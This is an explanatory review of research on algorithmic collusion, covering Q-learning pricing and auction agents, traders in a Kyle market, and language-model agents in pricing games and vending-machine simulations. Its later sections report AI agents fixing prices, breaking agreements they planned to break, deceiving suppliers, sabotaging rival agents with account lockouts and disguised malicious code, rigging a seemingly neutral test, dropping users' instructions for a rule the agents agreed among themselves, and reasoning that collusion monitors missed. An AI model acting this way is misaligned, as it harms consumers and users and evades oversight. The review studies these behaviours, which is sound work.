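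Data from real markets give some reason for concern. Klein describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, who used changes in each station's pricing behaviour to infer when it had adopted an algorithm. Where two competing stations had both adopted one, margins rose by an average of 28 percent. The increase was gradual, which is consistent with the algorithms learning to keep prices high, but the researchers could not see how the algorithms worked or test how one would respond if the other cut its price.

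## Bidding and trading algorithms that stop competing hard

Agents that bid in auctions or trade securities can earn more by competing less hard, as agents in a pricing game can by charging high prices, but their restraint is harder to recognise. A bidder may bid low because the item is worth little to them, and a trader may place a small order out of sensible caution. Researchers can tell the difference in an experiment because they set the item's value and can calculate what competitive agents would do.

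### Low bids in first-price auctions

Websites sell advertising space through automated auctions, and advertisers often leave the bidding to software. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid in a first-price auction, or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning agents bid against each other in up to a million auctions of one kind or the other.

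The item was worth 1 to both agents, which could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If they bid the same amount, each won half the time. The agents had no memory of earlier auctions and kept a single estimate for each of the 19 bids. In both kinds of auction, both agents bidding 0.95 is a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

Across 1,000 runs, the average price was 0.95 in the second-price auctions and 0.24 in the first-price auctions. Final bids in the first-price auctions also varied widely from run to run.

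Repeated-game theory does not predict this gap. If both bidders bid 0.05 and threaten to bid 0.95 forever if either deviates, the arrangement holds in either format once the discount factor is above about a half. Taking turns to win is easier to sustain in second-price auctions, because the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 and still pay only 0.05, so its rival would gain almost nothing by interfering. Both arrangements also require bidders to respond to earlier auctions, which these agents could not do.

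### Why the bids come back down

The explanation lies in what a bidder learns after outbidding its rival. The table gives the average profits of bidders A and B for a few pairs of bids:

| Bids (A, B) | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| 0.35, 0.30 | 0.65, 0 | 0.70, 0 |
| 0.80, 0.30 | 0.20, 0 | 0.70, 0 |
| 0.35, 0.35 | 0.325, 0.325 | 0.325, 0.325 |
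| 0.80, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 |

Suppose A and B both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, and A sometimes tries other bids at random. A earns most at 0.35, just above B's bid, and would earn less at 0.80 than it does now, so it moves to 0.35. B now loses every time, so its estimate for 0.30 falls and it starts trying other bids. If B also ends up at 0.35, each earns 0.325, slightly less than when both bid 0.30. A still has its old, higher estimate for 0.30, because it updates only the estimate for the bid it makes, so it tries 0.30 again. If B tries a lower bid at about the same time, the two can return to 0.30.

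In the second-price auction, A pays B's bid of 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.80, so it gains nothing by bidding closer to B. If A settles on 0.80, B must bid at least that much to win, and both may end up bidding high. If one then tries a lower bid, the other gains nothing by lowering its own, because the winner already pays only the lower bid.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations. One was that agents learn to bid 0.95 more easily in a second-price auction because no other bid ever does better. But when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, so that other bids sometimes did better, agents still bid competitively as long as the losing bid counted for most of the price. Another was that fewer higher bids are profitable in a first-price auction, so agents trying bids at random seldom find one. Restricting them to trying bids one step up or down barely changed the results.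 A third was that agents in second-price auctions fail to discover low bids. However, when both agents started at 0.40 and explored enough, their bids climbed back to 0.95, while bids in first-price auctions stayed low.

The researchers then added an artificial pull towards low bids, and bids fell in the second-price auctions too. This shows that such a pull is enough to produce low bids, but not that the pull that arises naturally works exactly as described.

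The low bids are not a cartel enforced by punishment. With this experiment's learning settings, an agent's estimated value of steadily bidding 0.30 is about 35, because it includes discounted future profit. Losing one auction lowers that estimate by less than 0.02. If an experimenter forced one bidder to outbid the other once, the other would usually keep bidding as before, and the deviation would be profitable.

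The agents also did much worse than a well-run cartel, in which both would have bid 0.05. A bid of 0.05 almost never wins while the other agent is bidding at random, so an agent has little chance to learn that it could be profitable. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added negative bids, which amounted to staying out of the auction, the agents settled on the lowest positive bid more often.

### Telling bidders what it took to win

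When Google switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began telling buyers the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their agents this information and had them use it to update the estimates for all 19 bids after every auction.

After a tie at 0.35, an agent can now calculate that 0.30 would have earned nothing and 0.40 would have earned 0.60. Its estimate for 0.30 falls, so it no longer tends to return to lower bids, and its estimate for 0.40 rises. In 500 first-price runs, bids rose almost to the competitive level and tended to stop at 0.90. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) points out that the first-price auction also has a Nash equilibrium in which both agents bid 0.90. Learning from unchosen actions eliminated spontaneous coupling in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason.

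The information helps only if the bidding software uses it in this way. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents with memory might instead use it to detect and punish higher bids, a possibility they did not test.

Later experiments suggest that the gap between the two formats may not generalise. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* repeated the original experiment and found that the low bids depended on the settings for the agents' estimates of what each bid would earn. Banchio and Skrzypacz had started every estimate above anything a bid could earn, so that agents would try every bid. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) found that with simple Q-learners the format had a negligible effect on revenue, and the number of bidders mattered more. Second-price auctions earned more when the bidders were contextual bandits, which learn what to bid in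 different circumstances but ignore effects on later auctions. With algorithms that pace their spending, first-price auctions earned more. An auctioneer therefore needs to know how its bidders learn before using the original result to choose a format.

### Hiding among noise traders

The economist Albert Kyle published the standard model of trading on private information in 1985. In the model, informed traders know what an asset will turn out to be worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total of their orders, so it can't tell which are from informed traders. It raises the price when buying exceeds selling and lowers it when selling exceeds buying. Noise traders' orders help hide those of the informed traders, but the more the informed traders order, the further they move the price against themselves.

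The asset's value, v, and its price are both measured from the asset's average value. The market maker sets the price at λ times the total order. A trader earns v minus the price on each unit it orders. Its intensity is the size of its order per unit of v, so a trader with an intensity of 0.5 buys half a unit when v is 1.

Tran and Yu give benchmarks for two informed traders when noise orders vary as much as the asset's value. In competition, each has an intensity of 0.71. In a cartel, each has an intensity of 0.53 and earns 9/8 of the competitive profit. These figures keep λ at its competitive value, about 0.47. With v at 1 and the noise averaged out, the calculation is as follows:

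| Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.236 and 0.236 |
| 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.265 and 0.265 |
| 0.80 and 0.53 | 0.625 | 0.298 and 0.199 |

Each trader would like to order more while the other holds back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Enforcing restraint is harder than in the pricing game because traders see only the price, not each other's orders. A jump in the price might mean a rival has ordered too much, or only that noise traders happened to be buying.

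### Answering aggressive orders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the informed traders with Q-learning agents. It also adds "information-insensitive investors", who buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above, without trying to infer what others know. When there are many of these investors, the market maker mainly tries to balance orders, and the price closely follows the informed traders' orders unless noise outweighs them. When there are few, the market maker mainly tries to estimate the asset's value. Informed traders must then keep their orders small to protect their advantage, so noise dominates the price.

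Each agent observed the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. With 3,100 possible states and 15 order sizes, each agent had 46,500 estimates to learn. Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, so a firm would have to do it in simulation, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do.

With many information-insensitive investors and little noise, two agents reached an average profit index of about 0.75. Their profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the way to the 12.5 percent a cartel would gain.

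Dou and colleagues then tested a deviation by forcing one trader to order more aggressively for a single period, which raised its profit and cost its rival money. In the next period, both traders ordered aggressively and earned less than usual.

Another test moved the price with an unexpected noise order instead of changing a trader's order. A shock equal to 0.25 percent of a trader's average order produced no response on average. Shocks of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all led to aggressive orders of about the same size in the next period, with a weaker response in the period after. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back until the price crosses a threshold and then compete hard for a while. Because the agents respond to the price and not to the rival's order, noise can set off the same punishment as a deviation.

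When the researchers stopped showing the agents the previous price, the profit index fell to zero. The change also left the agents with fewer estimates to learn, but together with the deviation test, the result is strong evidence that the agents' responses to the price sustained the high profits. Numerical tests suggested that the strategies were close to a Nash equilibrium.

The agents can learn this pattern without working out what a rival has done. Early in training, aggressive orders earn the most because the other trader is acting at random. Once both order aggressively, profits fall, and so does the estimated value of aggressive orders. For states that follow a moderate price movement, cautious orders eventually come to have the higher estimated value. Cautious orders keep the next price movement moderate too, so the agents stay in states where caution earns well. After a large price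 movement, ordering aggressively is still the better choice.

### Abandoning aggressive orders after bad luck

When noise was high, the agents still traded cautiously, but for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Noise affects the profit on a large order more than on a small one, so large orders sometimes bring large losses. An agent may then stop placing them before it has learned what they earn on average.

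The numbers in this example are invented. While its rival is cautious, a trader earns an average of 10 from a cautious order and 11 from an aggressive order three times as large. Noise adds or subtracts 10 for the cautious order and 30 for the aggressive one. The trader's learning rate is 0.1, and its estimates of both average profits start correct. It considers only current profit and has almost stopped trying orders at random.

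1. The trader places the aggressive order. Noise traders happen to buy at the same time, and it loses 19. Its estimate for the aggressive order falls from 11 to 8.
2. The cautious order now has the higher estimate, 10, so the trader switches to it.
3. The estimate for the aggressive order stays at 8, although the true average is still 11, because the trader updates only the order it places.
4. An unlucky cautious order earns 0 and lowers its estimate only from 10 to 9. It would take three such results in a row to bring the estimate below 8.

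Good luck has a less lasting effect than bad luck. If the first aggressive order had earned 41, its estimate would have risen to 14 and the trader would have kept using it. Two unlucky results in a row would then have lowered the estimate to 10.7 and then 7.7, and the trader would have switched to cautious orders. It may return to aggressive orders after a run of bad luck with cautious ones, but the larger swings in what aggressive orders earn make it more likely to abandon them again.

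This is a mistake for each trader alone, since an aggressive order would earn 11 instead of 10. But if both ordered aggressively, each might earn only 8, so both earn more when they both make the mistake.

The deviation test fits this account. At high noise, a trader forced to order aggressively earned more and its rival lost money, but neither changed its behaviour in the following periods. Profits alone could not have distinguished this from the low-noise case, because with many information-insensitive investors, each agent earned about 54 per period whether the standard deviation of the noise orders was 0.1 or 100.

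### Telling the two routes apart

Answering aggression depends on how rivals respond, so each trader has a reason to hold back. Over-pruning depends on an error that both traders make, and neither needs to respond to the other. This leads to different results when the market or the agents change:

| | Answering aggression | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appeared | Low noise and many information-insensitive investors | High noise, or few such investors at any noise level |
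| After a forced aggressive order | Both traders order aggressively | No response |
| More noise | Lower profit index | Higher profit index |
| More patient agents | Higher profit index | Little change |

The effects of noise and patience are useful evidence because they don't depend on interpreting a single response. More noise makes deviations harder to detect, which should weaken the first mechanism, but it also makes unlucky losses larger, which should strengthen the second. The experiments found both effects. Adding traders is less informative because it generally lowered the index in both cases.

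The evidence for over-pruning has held up better than the evidence that agents punish aggressive trading. Tran and Yu found that rivals did not respond to deviations in the main trading runs with Q-learners, and responded only weakly at low noise, where deviating was still profitable. But their market had no information-insensitive investors, so it did not reproduce the conditions in which Dou and colleagues found punishment. Over-pruning disappeared when agents also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. It therefore seems to require agents that learn only from the orders they place, which qualifies Dou and colleagues' description of it as a generic feature of reinforcement learning.

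The agents in these experiments stored their estimates in tables. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) examines whether agents that use deep reinforcement learning to execute trades collude.

Another objection concerns the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, a newspaper-style opinion column, argues that there can be no secret agreement where the researchers themselves deny any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Agents collude if they earn more than they would in competition and each could gain briefly by deviating at the others' expense. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense. Brown's objection is strongest for over-pruning, because traders that never respond to each other enforce nothing. At low noise,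 the agents behave much more like an enforced cartel, even though they never agreed to form one.

The distinction also matters to regulators because limiting what trading agents can remember might stop them from responding to aggressive orders but, Dou and colleagues warn, could make over-pruning worse.

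## Language-model agents in simulated markets

The pricing and trading agents described so far began with no knowledge of markets and tried prices or orders at random until they found profitable ones. A large language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about competition before it sets its first price, and it rarely tries actions that this training makes unlikely. Researchers have put such models in simulated markets in two ways. A few train the model further on the profits it earns there, so that it learns during the experiment as a Q-learner does. Most only describe the market in a prompt and ask the model to act, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Tran and Yu did both, and the models they trained further are better evidence of what an agent can learn from a market.

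### Copying a market to test for enforcement

The deviation test that Calvano and colleagues used on Q-learners is harder to apply to a language model, because chance affects its answers. A rival that lowers its price after a forced cut might have done so anyway. Tran and Yu therefore copied a running market, including each agent's record of past play, and gave both versions the same random draws from then on. In one version, they forced an agent to cut its price for a single period. For example, if both firms charge 1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period of the altered version and 1.81 in the untouched one.

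To check the method, the researchers also copied markets without forcing a cut. The rivals' later actions were identical in 94 to 98 percent of calls for models run on the researchers' own computers, but in 23 to 45 percent for a model reached through OpenAI's service, which does not fully control the random draws. This makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier, though the test without a cut showed no bias.

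The researchers counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than that of a rival maximising its current profit and the cut was unprofitable. They added three other checks:

- They tested agents that had no reason to collude, such as agents told or trained to care only about the current period.
- They multiplied all costs and prices by 10. An equilibrium stays at the same point between the competitive and monopoly prices when the currency changes, whereas a fixed rule such as "add half a unit to cost" does not.
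- They tested models with instructions to punish, to confirm that the audit would detect it. One model, told to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a period at the competitive price, lowered its price by 1.72 times the cut, and the cut lost money.

### What each training partner taught

The market was the one Calvano and colleagues used, with a production cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Before training, it did not respond to its rival's price. Its median price was 8.60, so it sold very little and earned 13 percent of the competitive profit.

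Tran and Yu trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method common in language-model training. The model plays eight 16-period sessions that share the same random draws. Each price is scored by the discounted profit from that period onwards, minus the average for the same period across the eight sessions. Training makes the model more likely to set prices with positive scores.

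The researchers trained the model against itself, against a scripted rival that played tit-for-tat by copying the model's last price, and against a scripted cheater. The cheater normally charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cut it by 10 to 25 percent about half the time. After each kind of training, they paired the model with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10 percent. These are the results for the first training run of each kind, with the effect of the cut given as a share of one period's competitive profit:

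| Trained against | Price charged | Profit relative to competition | Rival's response to the cut | Effect on the firm that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1.50 | 1.05 times | None | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 times | None | +0.39 |
| The cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost. When the researchers multiplied the currency by 10, so that the cost was 10 and the competitive price 14.73, it still added 0.50 and earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. It had learned a fixed markup that suited the training market but nothing about its rival. A copy of the model never cheats systematically, so self-play gave it no experience with a rival whose price cuts it needed to respond to.

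When trained against tit-for-tat, the model learned that undercutting was unprofitable, because the rival matched every cut one period later. It had no chance to learn how to respond to a rival's cut, because tit-for-tat never cuts first. Two copies of this model therefore charge a high price, each behaving as if the other would retaliate against a cut. Neither would retaliate, so either could profitably undercut the other. All three training runs against tit-for-tat produced this result.

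The model trained against the cheater learned to copy its rival's last price, which amounts to tit-for-tat. In training, this exploited the cheater rather than disciplining it. After a cut, the cheater often went straight back to the monopoly price whether or not the model had responded. If the cheater charged 1.70 in one period and 1.93 in the next, a model that copied the 1.70 would undercut it and earn about 0.41 instead of 0.34. The same habit made undercutting unprofitable only when the model played against a copy of itself, so the enforcement was a by-product of learning to exploit the cheater.

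The two pairs that charged 2.00 hardly ever changed their prices, so a statistical analysis of their price records would be unable to tell them apart. Their behavior differed as soon as the price cut was forced.

### How thin the enforcement was

The market's demand formula shows why matching deters some price cuts and not others. Suppose both firms charge 2.00 and one cuts its price for a single period. In the next period its rival matches the cut while the first firm, copying its rival's earlier price, returns to 2.00. After that, both stay at the lower price. The table gives the change in the first firm's profit, and the last column adds up nine periods at a discount factor of 0.95, as a share of one period's competitive profit:

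| Size of cut | Period of the cut | Next period | Each later period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.051 | −0.047 | +0.004 | +0.12 |
| 10% | +0.088 | −0.097 | −0.007 | −0.18 |
| 20% | +0.094 | −0.190 | −0.061 | −1.87 |

The total for a 10 percent cut equals the loss that Tran and Yu measured, so this simplified sequence is probably close to what happened. A 5 percent cut to 1.90 is profitable even though the rival matches it, because the original price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price and both firms earn more at 1.90. The pair is therefore not at a Nash equilibrium.

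A 10 percent cut is close to the point where cheating stops paying, and small differences between training runs determined the result. Of nine runs against the cheater, seven produced copies that held prices well above the competitive level. In four of the seven, the 10 percent cut lost money, in two cases narrowly. In the other three, the firms took turns charging the lower price, and the cut was profitable. The copies from the remaining two runs undercut each other until prices collapsed.

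Four in nine is a rough estimate, with a 95 percent interval from 14 to 79 percent. Other models, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, produced an enforced high price in three of nine runs when trained against the same cheater. Replacing GRPO with proximal policy optimisation, the method used in hide-and-seek, produced an enforced high price in all three runs, although one of those results was narrow and did not recur when the researchers repeated the test.

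### The price war that the models seldom tried

The model could have stopped the cheating for ten periods by answering a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the cheater's own. This price war cost 27 percent of a period's competitive profit. But over a 16-period session, a model that held the monopoly price and answered every cut with a price war would have earned 5 percent more than one that matched the cuts.

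No language model learned unaided to answer a cheat with a war. Tran and Yu calculated that a war early in a session would have earned more than matching, by about one period's competitive profit, so training would have reinforced it strongly. But each of the nine runs tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheat. GRPO compares each session with the average of its group of eight, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight respond in the same way.

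Larger models might not have done better. Before any training, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters tried the war twice in more than 31,000 answers. Two small Llama models tried it in 1.5 percent of their answers.

One reason may be that a model can match a rival by repeating the rival's last price, which is already in its prompt, while starting a price war requires a price that appears nowhere in the prompt. To see how readily the models copy numbers, the researchers added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, a price low enough for a price war in response to any cut. Sixteen of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B opened at exactly 1.34 in at least 97 percent of sessions, and none did so without the line. No rival had yet cut its price, so they were copying the number rather than responding to a cut.

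Q-learners have no such preference for familiar numbers, because they try every price at random. Against the same cheater, they learned to fight a price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience as the language models had. With the same amount, they learned it in only one run of 50. Even so, when each learner played against a copy of itself, only ten of the 50 pairs formed a cartel that enforced high prices.

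The researchers then forced the price war into training by substituting it for one in ten of the model's responses to a cheat and updating the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model went on to choose the war in 30 to 58 percent of its own responses. In three of the runs, however, it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it, such as after a cut from the monopoly price. Copies of the model settled near 2.00, and they responded to a cut from that price, which was a different situation, by matching it just once. Like the hiders in hide-and-seek, the agents did not carry the skill far beyond the conditions in which they had learned it.

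Training in the Kyle market, where informed traders hide their orders among random ones, also produced a fixed rule. Two copies of Qwen3-0.6B learned to order exactly the number given as the asset's value. On an index of trading intensity where 0 is competition and 1 a cartel, two traders who each order b units per unit of value score

4 × (1 − √2 · b/s)

where s is the amount of noise relative to how much the value varies. With b at 1, the formula gives 1.17 when s is 2 and −1.66 when s is 1. The measured scores were 1.18 and −1.62. The same habit thus looks like a cartel in one market and like very aggressive competition in another. A trader with no rival at all placed the same orders.

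Tran and Yu acknowledge several limits to these results. They trained models of at most 4 billion parameters, adjusting a small set of added weights over a few hundred updates, and the models played only against themselves or a scripted rival. Bigger models or longer training might produce strategies that did not appear in these runs. Price cuts that fell just short of deterring the cheater also had no effect on it, and the price war might have been easier to learn against a rival that milder cuts could partly deter. The audit forces price cuts that last only one period, so it would not detect a strategy that punishes only persistent cheating.

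### Prompted models and the question of discovery

If a model fixes prices when given only a prompt, that shows it will do so in the situation described, which matters to anyone thinking of deploying it. It is much weaker evidence that the model discovered the strategy, because its training text almost certainly includes accounts of cartels, price wars and antitrust cases. A model asked to run a firm may reproduce what firms in those accounts do.

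Behaviour can also depend on details of the prompt unrelated to incentives. Tran and Yu described the same market in different words to Qwen3-8B, which traded alone. In a market where the best order was 2.00 per unit of value, it ordered 0.82 under their original description and 1.60 under a terser one. In the pricing game, two copies of the model charged far more than the monopoly price in the original currency, but almost exactly the monopoly price in a currency that made all costs and prices ten times larger.

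The best-known study of prompted pricing agents is *Algorithmic collusion by large language models*, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. They reported that such agents, including GPT-4, kept prices above the competitive level. According to Tran and Yu, the study's evidence that the agents punished price cuts came partly from correlations: a firm tended to charge less after its rival had charged less. Fish and colleagues also examined what the agents wrote, and restarted agents with plans the researchers had inserted.

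Tran and Yu repeated the procedure with newer models and found the same kind of correlation in gpt-oss-20b when they told it to care only about the current period. Such an agent has no reason to punish anyone, so the correlation is not proof of punishment. But they did not test GPT-4, and they ran 100 to 150 periods instead of 300. Their result therefore weakens one part of the original evidence but does not show that the original agents did not punish.

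In an audit of nine prompted pricing agents, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, punished price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, but did not when told to consider only the current period. Although it punished price cuts, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

The models' writing was a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses, and openly available models did so in up to 16 percent, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. In the trading game, copies of Qwen3-8B that could exchange messages proposed acting together in about four out of five messages, yet none threatened a rival or responded to a forced deviation. Conversely, Tran and Yu cite work by Lee and Park in which monitoring the agents' written reasoning failed to detect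 collusion.

Firms can also avoid competing by each taking a different part of the market. Lin, Ojha, Cai and Chen reported in 2024 that language models selling several products divided the market this way. Specialising can be profitable without any understanding between firms, for instance if each makes one product more cheaply than the other does. A deviation test would force one firm to start selling the other's product and measure whether the other retaliated.

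Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that language models prompted to act as sellers could drift into high prices even without a channel for making agreements. Warnings against collusion often failed to prevent this when high prices remained profitable and nothing in the market enforced the warnings.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". It cannot have learned this from the game, because no price war had taken place yet.

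When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is much weaker. Sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they competed hard, and Anthropic does not report how high the prices were or what happened when an agent undercut the others.

The agents in these games may also coordinate easily because they are so alike. Another of Anthropic's experiments was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication. All the agents chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Tran and Yu cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which language-model agents colluded less when they differed from one another.

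### Vending machines and broken agreements

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings, to have 20 commercial models run a vending machine for a simulated year. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, each agent started with $500, found its own suppliers, set prices and dealt with complaints. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email one another.

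Three of the agents formed a price cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another charging less than the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war". The agents clearly understood, at least in words, that undercutting broke their agreement. It is less clear whether they enforced it, because the cartel's collapse does not show whether the member that cheated lost more from the break-up than it had gained by cheating.

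Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the misconduct was deliberate, citing the agents' reasoning logs. Those logs are better evidence of a plan than a price record would be, particularly where the agents wrote down a plan and then carried it out. But in the audited pricing games, agents' written reasoning differed from their behaviour often enough that a log alone should not be treated as proof that misconduct was deliberate.

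In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a similar test for one agent at a time, a model's score is the money it has at the end of the year. A multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts rival machines at the same location. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 played six games of it. Inc. Russia reports how one agreement began and ended:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell bottled drinks for less than $2.15. The bottles cost $1.50 wholesale.
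2. Once the others had agreed, it charged $2.14.
3. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day it cut its own price to $2.14.
4. GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulation's management and asked it to penalise Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. Management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

If the three had been sharing sales equally and every customer moved to the cheapest machine, GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone from earning 65 cents on a third of the bottles to 64 cents on all of them. Opus 5 ended this advantage by matching the cut, but the new price was only a cent below the old one, so GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost nothing. Deterring the undercutting would have taken a deeper or longer price cut in response. Agents in the Gifting game could keep to an alliance when the experimenters supplied binding contracts, but the agents selling bottles had no comparable mechanism.

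Opus 5 tried to gain leverage over its rivals by selling them stock wholesale. It offered discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it and threatened a price war if they refused. According to Inc. Russia, it proposed or joined price agreements in all six games, often while planning to break them. Inc. Russia and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both report that it broke 11 agreements across the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements anyway.

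These counts can't support a ranking of the models, because there were only six games and a model that enters more agreements has more of them to break. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the benchmark provides isolated observations more than a basis for firm comparisons.

Results also differed between models. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier Claude models did. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as moving back towards the behaviour of those earlier models. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that none of those three models colluded.

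Those three models played only four arena games, so they may still collude in others. All three deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four games, kept goods it had not paid for. The reward for making money had not changed, which suggests that how developers train the models affects whether they collude.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can compete for shared computing resources much as they compete for apples. In one experiment by Anthropic, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Huang and colleagues studied agents competing for cheap computing time and found that some repeatedly captured it by paying for priority, while others had to wait or could not afford the more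 expensive alternative. This is a form of exclusion, though the agents used a priority rule that the experimenters had provided.

The most direct sabotage occurred when agents could not all carry out their instructions. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours each for every model it tested.

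Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down the others' processes. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to label its Rust program as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would treat it as the rival's own work. Some agents planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

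Each agent's instructions rewarded only its own migration, yet a rival's success would undo its work. Harming a rival was therefore useful in the same way as tagging in Gathering, but the agents did not have to discover how by trial and error. Locking accounts and killing processes are routine tasks for a system administrator, and techniques for disguising malicious code are widely documented. The experiment shows how readily the agents used this knowledge against one another without being told to.

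How the conflict ended depended strongly on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, although in some of these one agent had first locked the others out and then restored their access. Agents that reached a truce often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

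Anthropic suggests that the older models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the others were trying to do. The different endings fit this explanation, but the models differ in many other ways. Giving every agent the others' instructions at the start would test it more directly. Sabotage should largely disappear if misunderstanding drives the conflict, but continue if the incompatible instructions are enough to cause it.

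In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by testing the programs' speed and letting the fastest one win. The agent working in Rust reasoned that it would probably win this contest, and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others while favouring Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and handed over the codebase. This ended the sabotage, but in doing so they abandoned their users' instructions in favour of a rule the agents had agreed among themselves.

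## Could the objectives alone have predicted these strategies?

The experimenters wrote the agents' objectives, so they knew them before training began. The table lists each objective with the environment rule that made the strategy possible. In the last column, "changed conditions" means that researchers altered the game or what the agents could observe, and the behaviour changed too.

| Case | Objective | Enabling rule | Learning algorithm | Strategy | Evidence |
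|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collect apples | A beam removes a rival for a time | Independent deep Q-networks | Tag rivals when apples are scarce | Changed conditions |
| Common-pool harvest | Collect apples | Only one agent has a beam | Independent deep Q-networks | Keep others out of a territory | Changed conditions |
| Hide-and-seek | Stay out of sight, or find the hiders | Hiders move first, and only they can undo their locks | Policy gradient in self-play | Lock the ramps away | Counts of behaviour and a variant game |
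| You Shall Not Pass | Win | The opponent no longer learns | Training against a frozen victim | Make the runner fall over | Changed conditions |
| Gifting | Hold the most chips | Contracts bind both sides | Independent actor-critic | Two agents shut out the third | Changed conditions |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Own payoff | Agents remember the last round | LOLA | Tit-for-tat | Policies read directly |
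| Prisoner's dilemma | Own payoff over the opponent's learning run | The opponent keeps learning | M-FOS | Extort and exploit the learner | Scores and policies |
| Pricing | Own discounted profit | Firms see the last prices | Q-learning | High prices, with price wars after cuts | Deviation test |
| First-price auction | Own discounted profit | The winner pays its own bid | Q-learning without memory | Low bids, with no punishment | Changed conditions |
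| Trading at low noise | Own discounted profit | Traders see the last price | Q-learning | Small orders until the price jumps | Deviation test |
| Pricing with language models | Own discounted profit | Firms see the last prices | GRPO against a cheating rival | Match the rival's cuts | Deviation test, enforced in 4 of 9 runs |

### What the cases share

Most of these agents competed for something scarce, such as apples, customers or a single prize. When apples were abundant in Gathering, agents had no reason to tag each other. Agents that excluded a rival also had a tool to do it with, such as a beam, a lock or a binding contract. But the experimenters supplied those tools, so the table can't show how often agents would find a way to exclude rivals in environments that nobody designed for the purpose.

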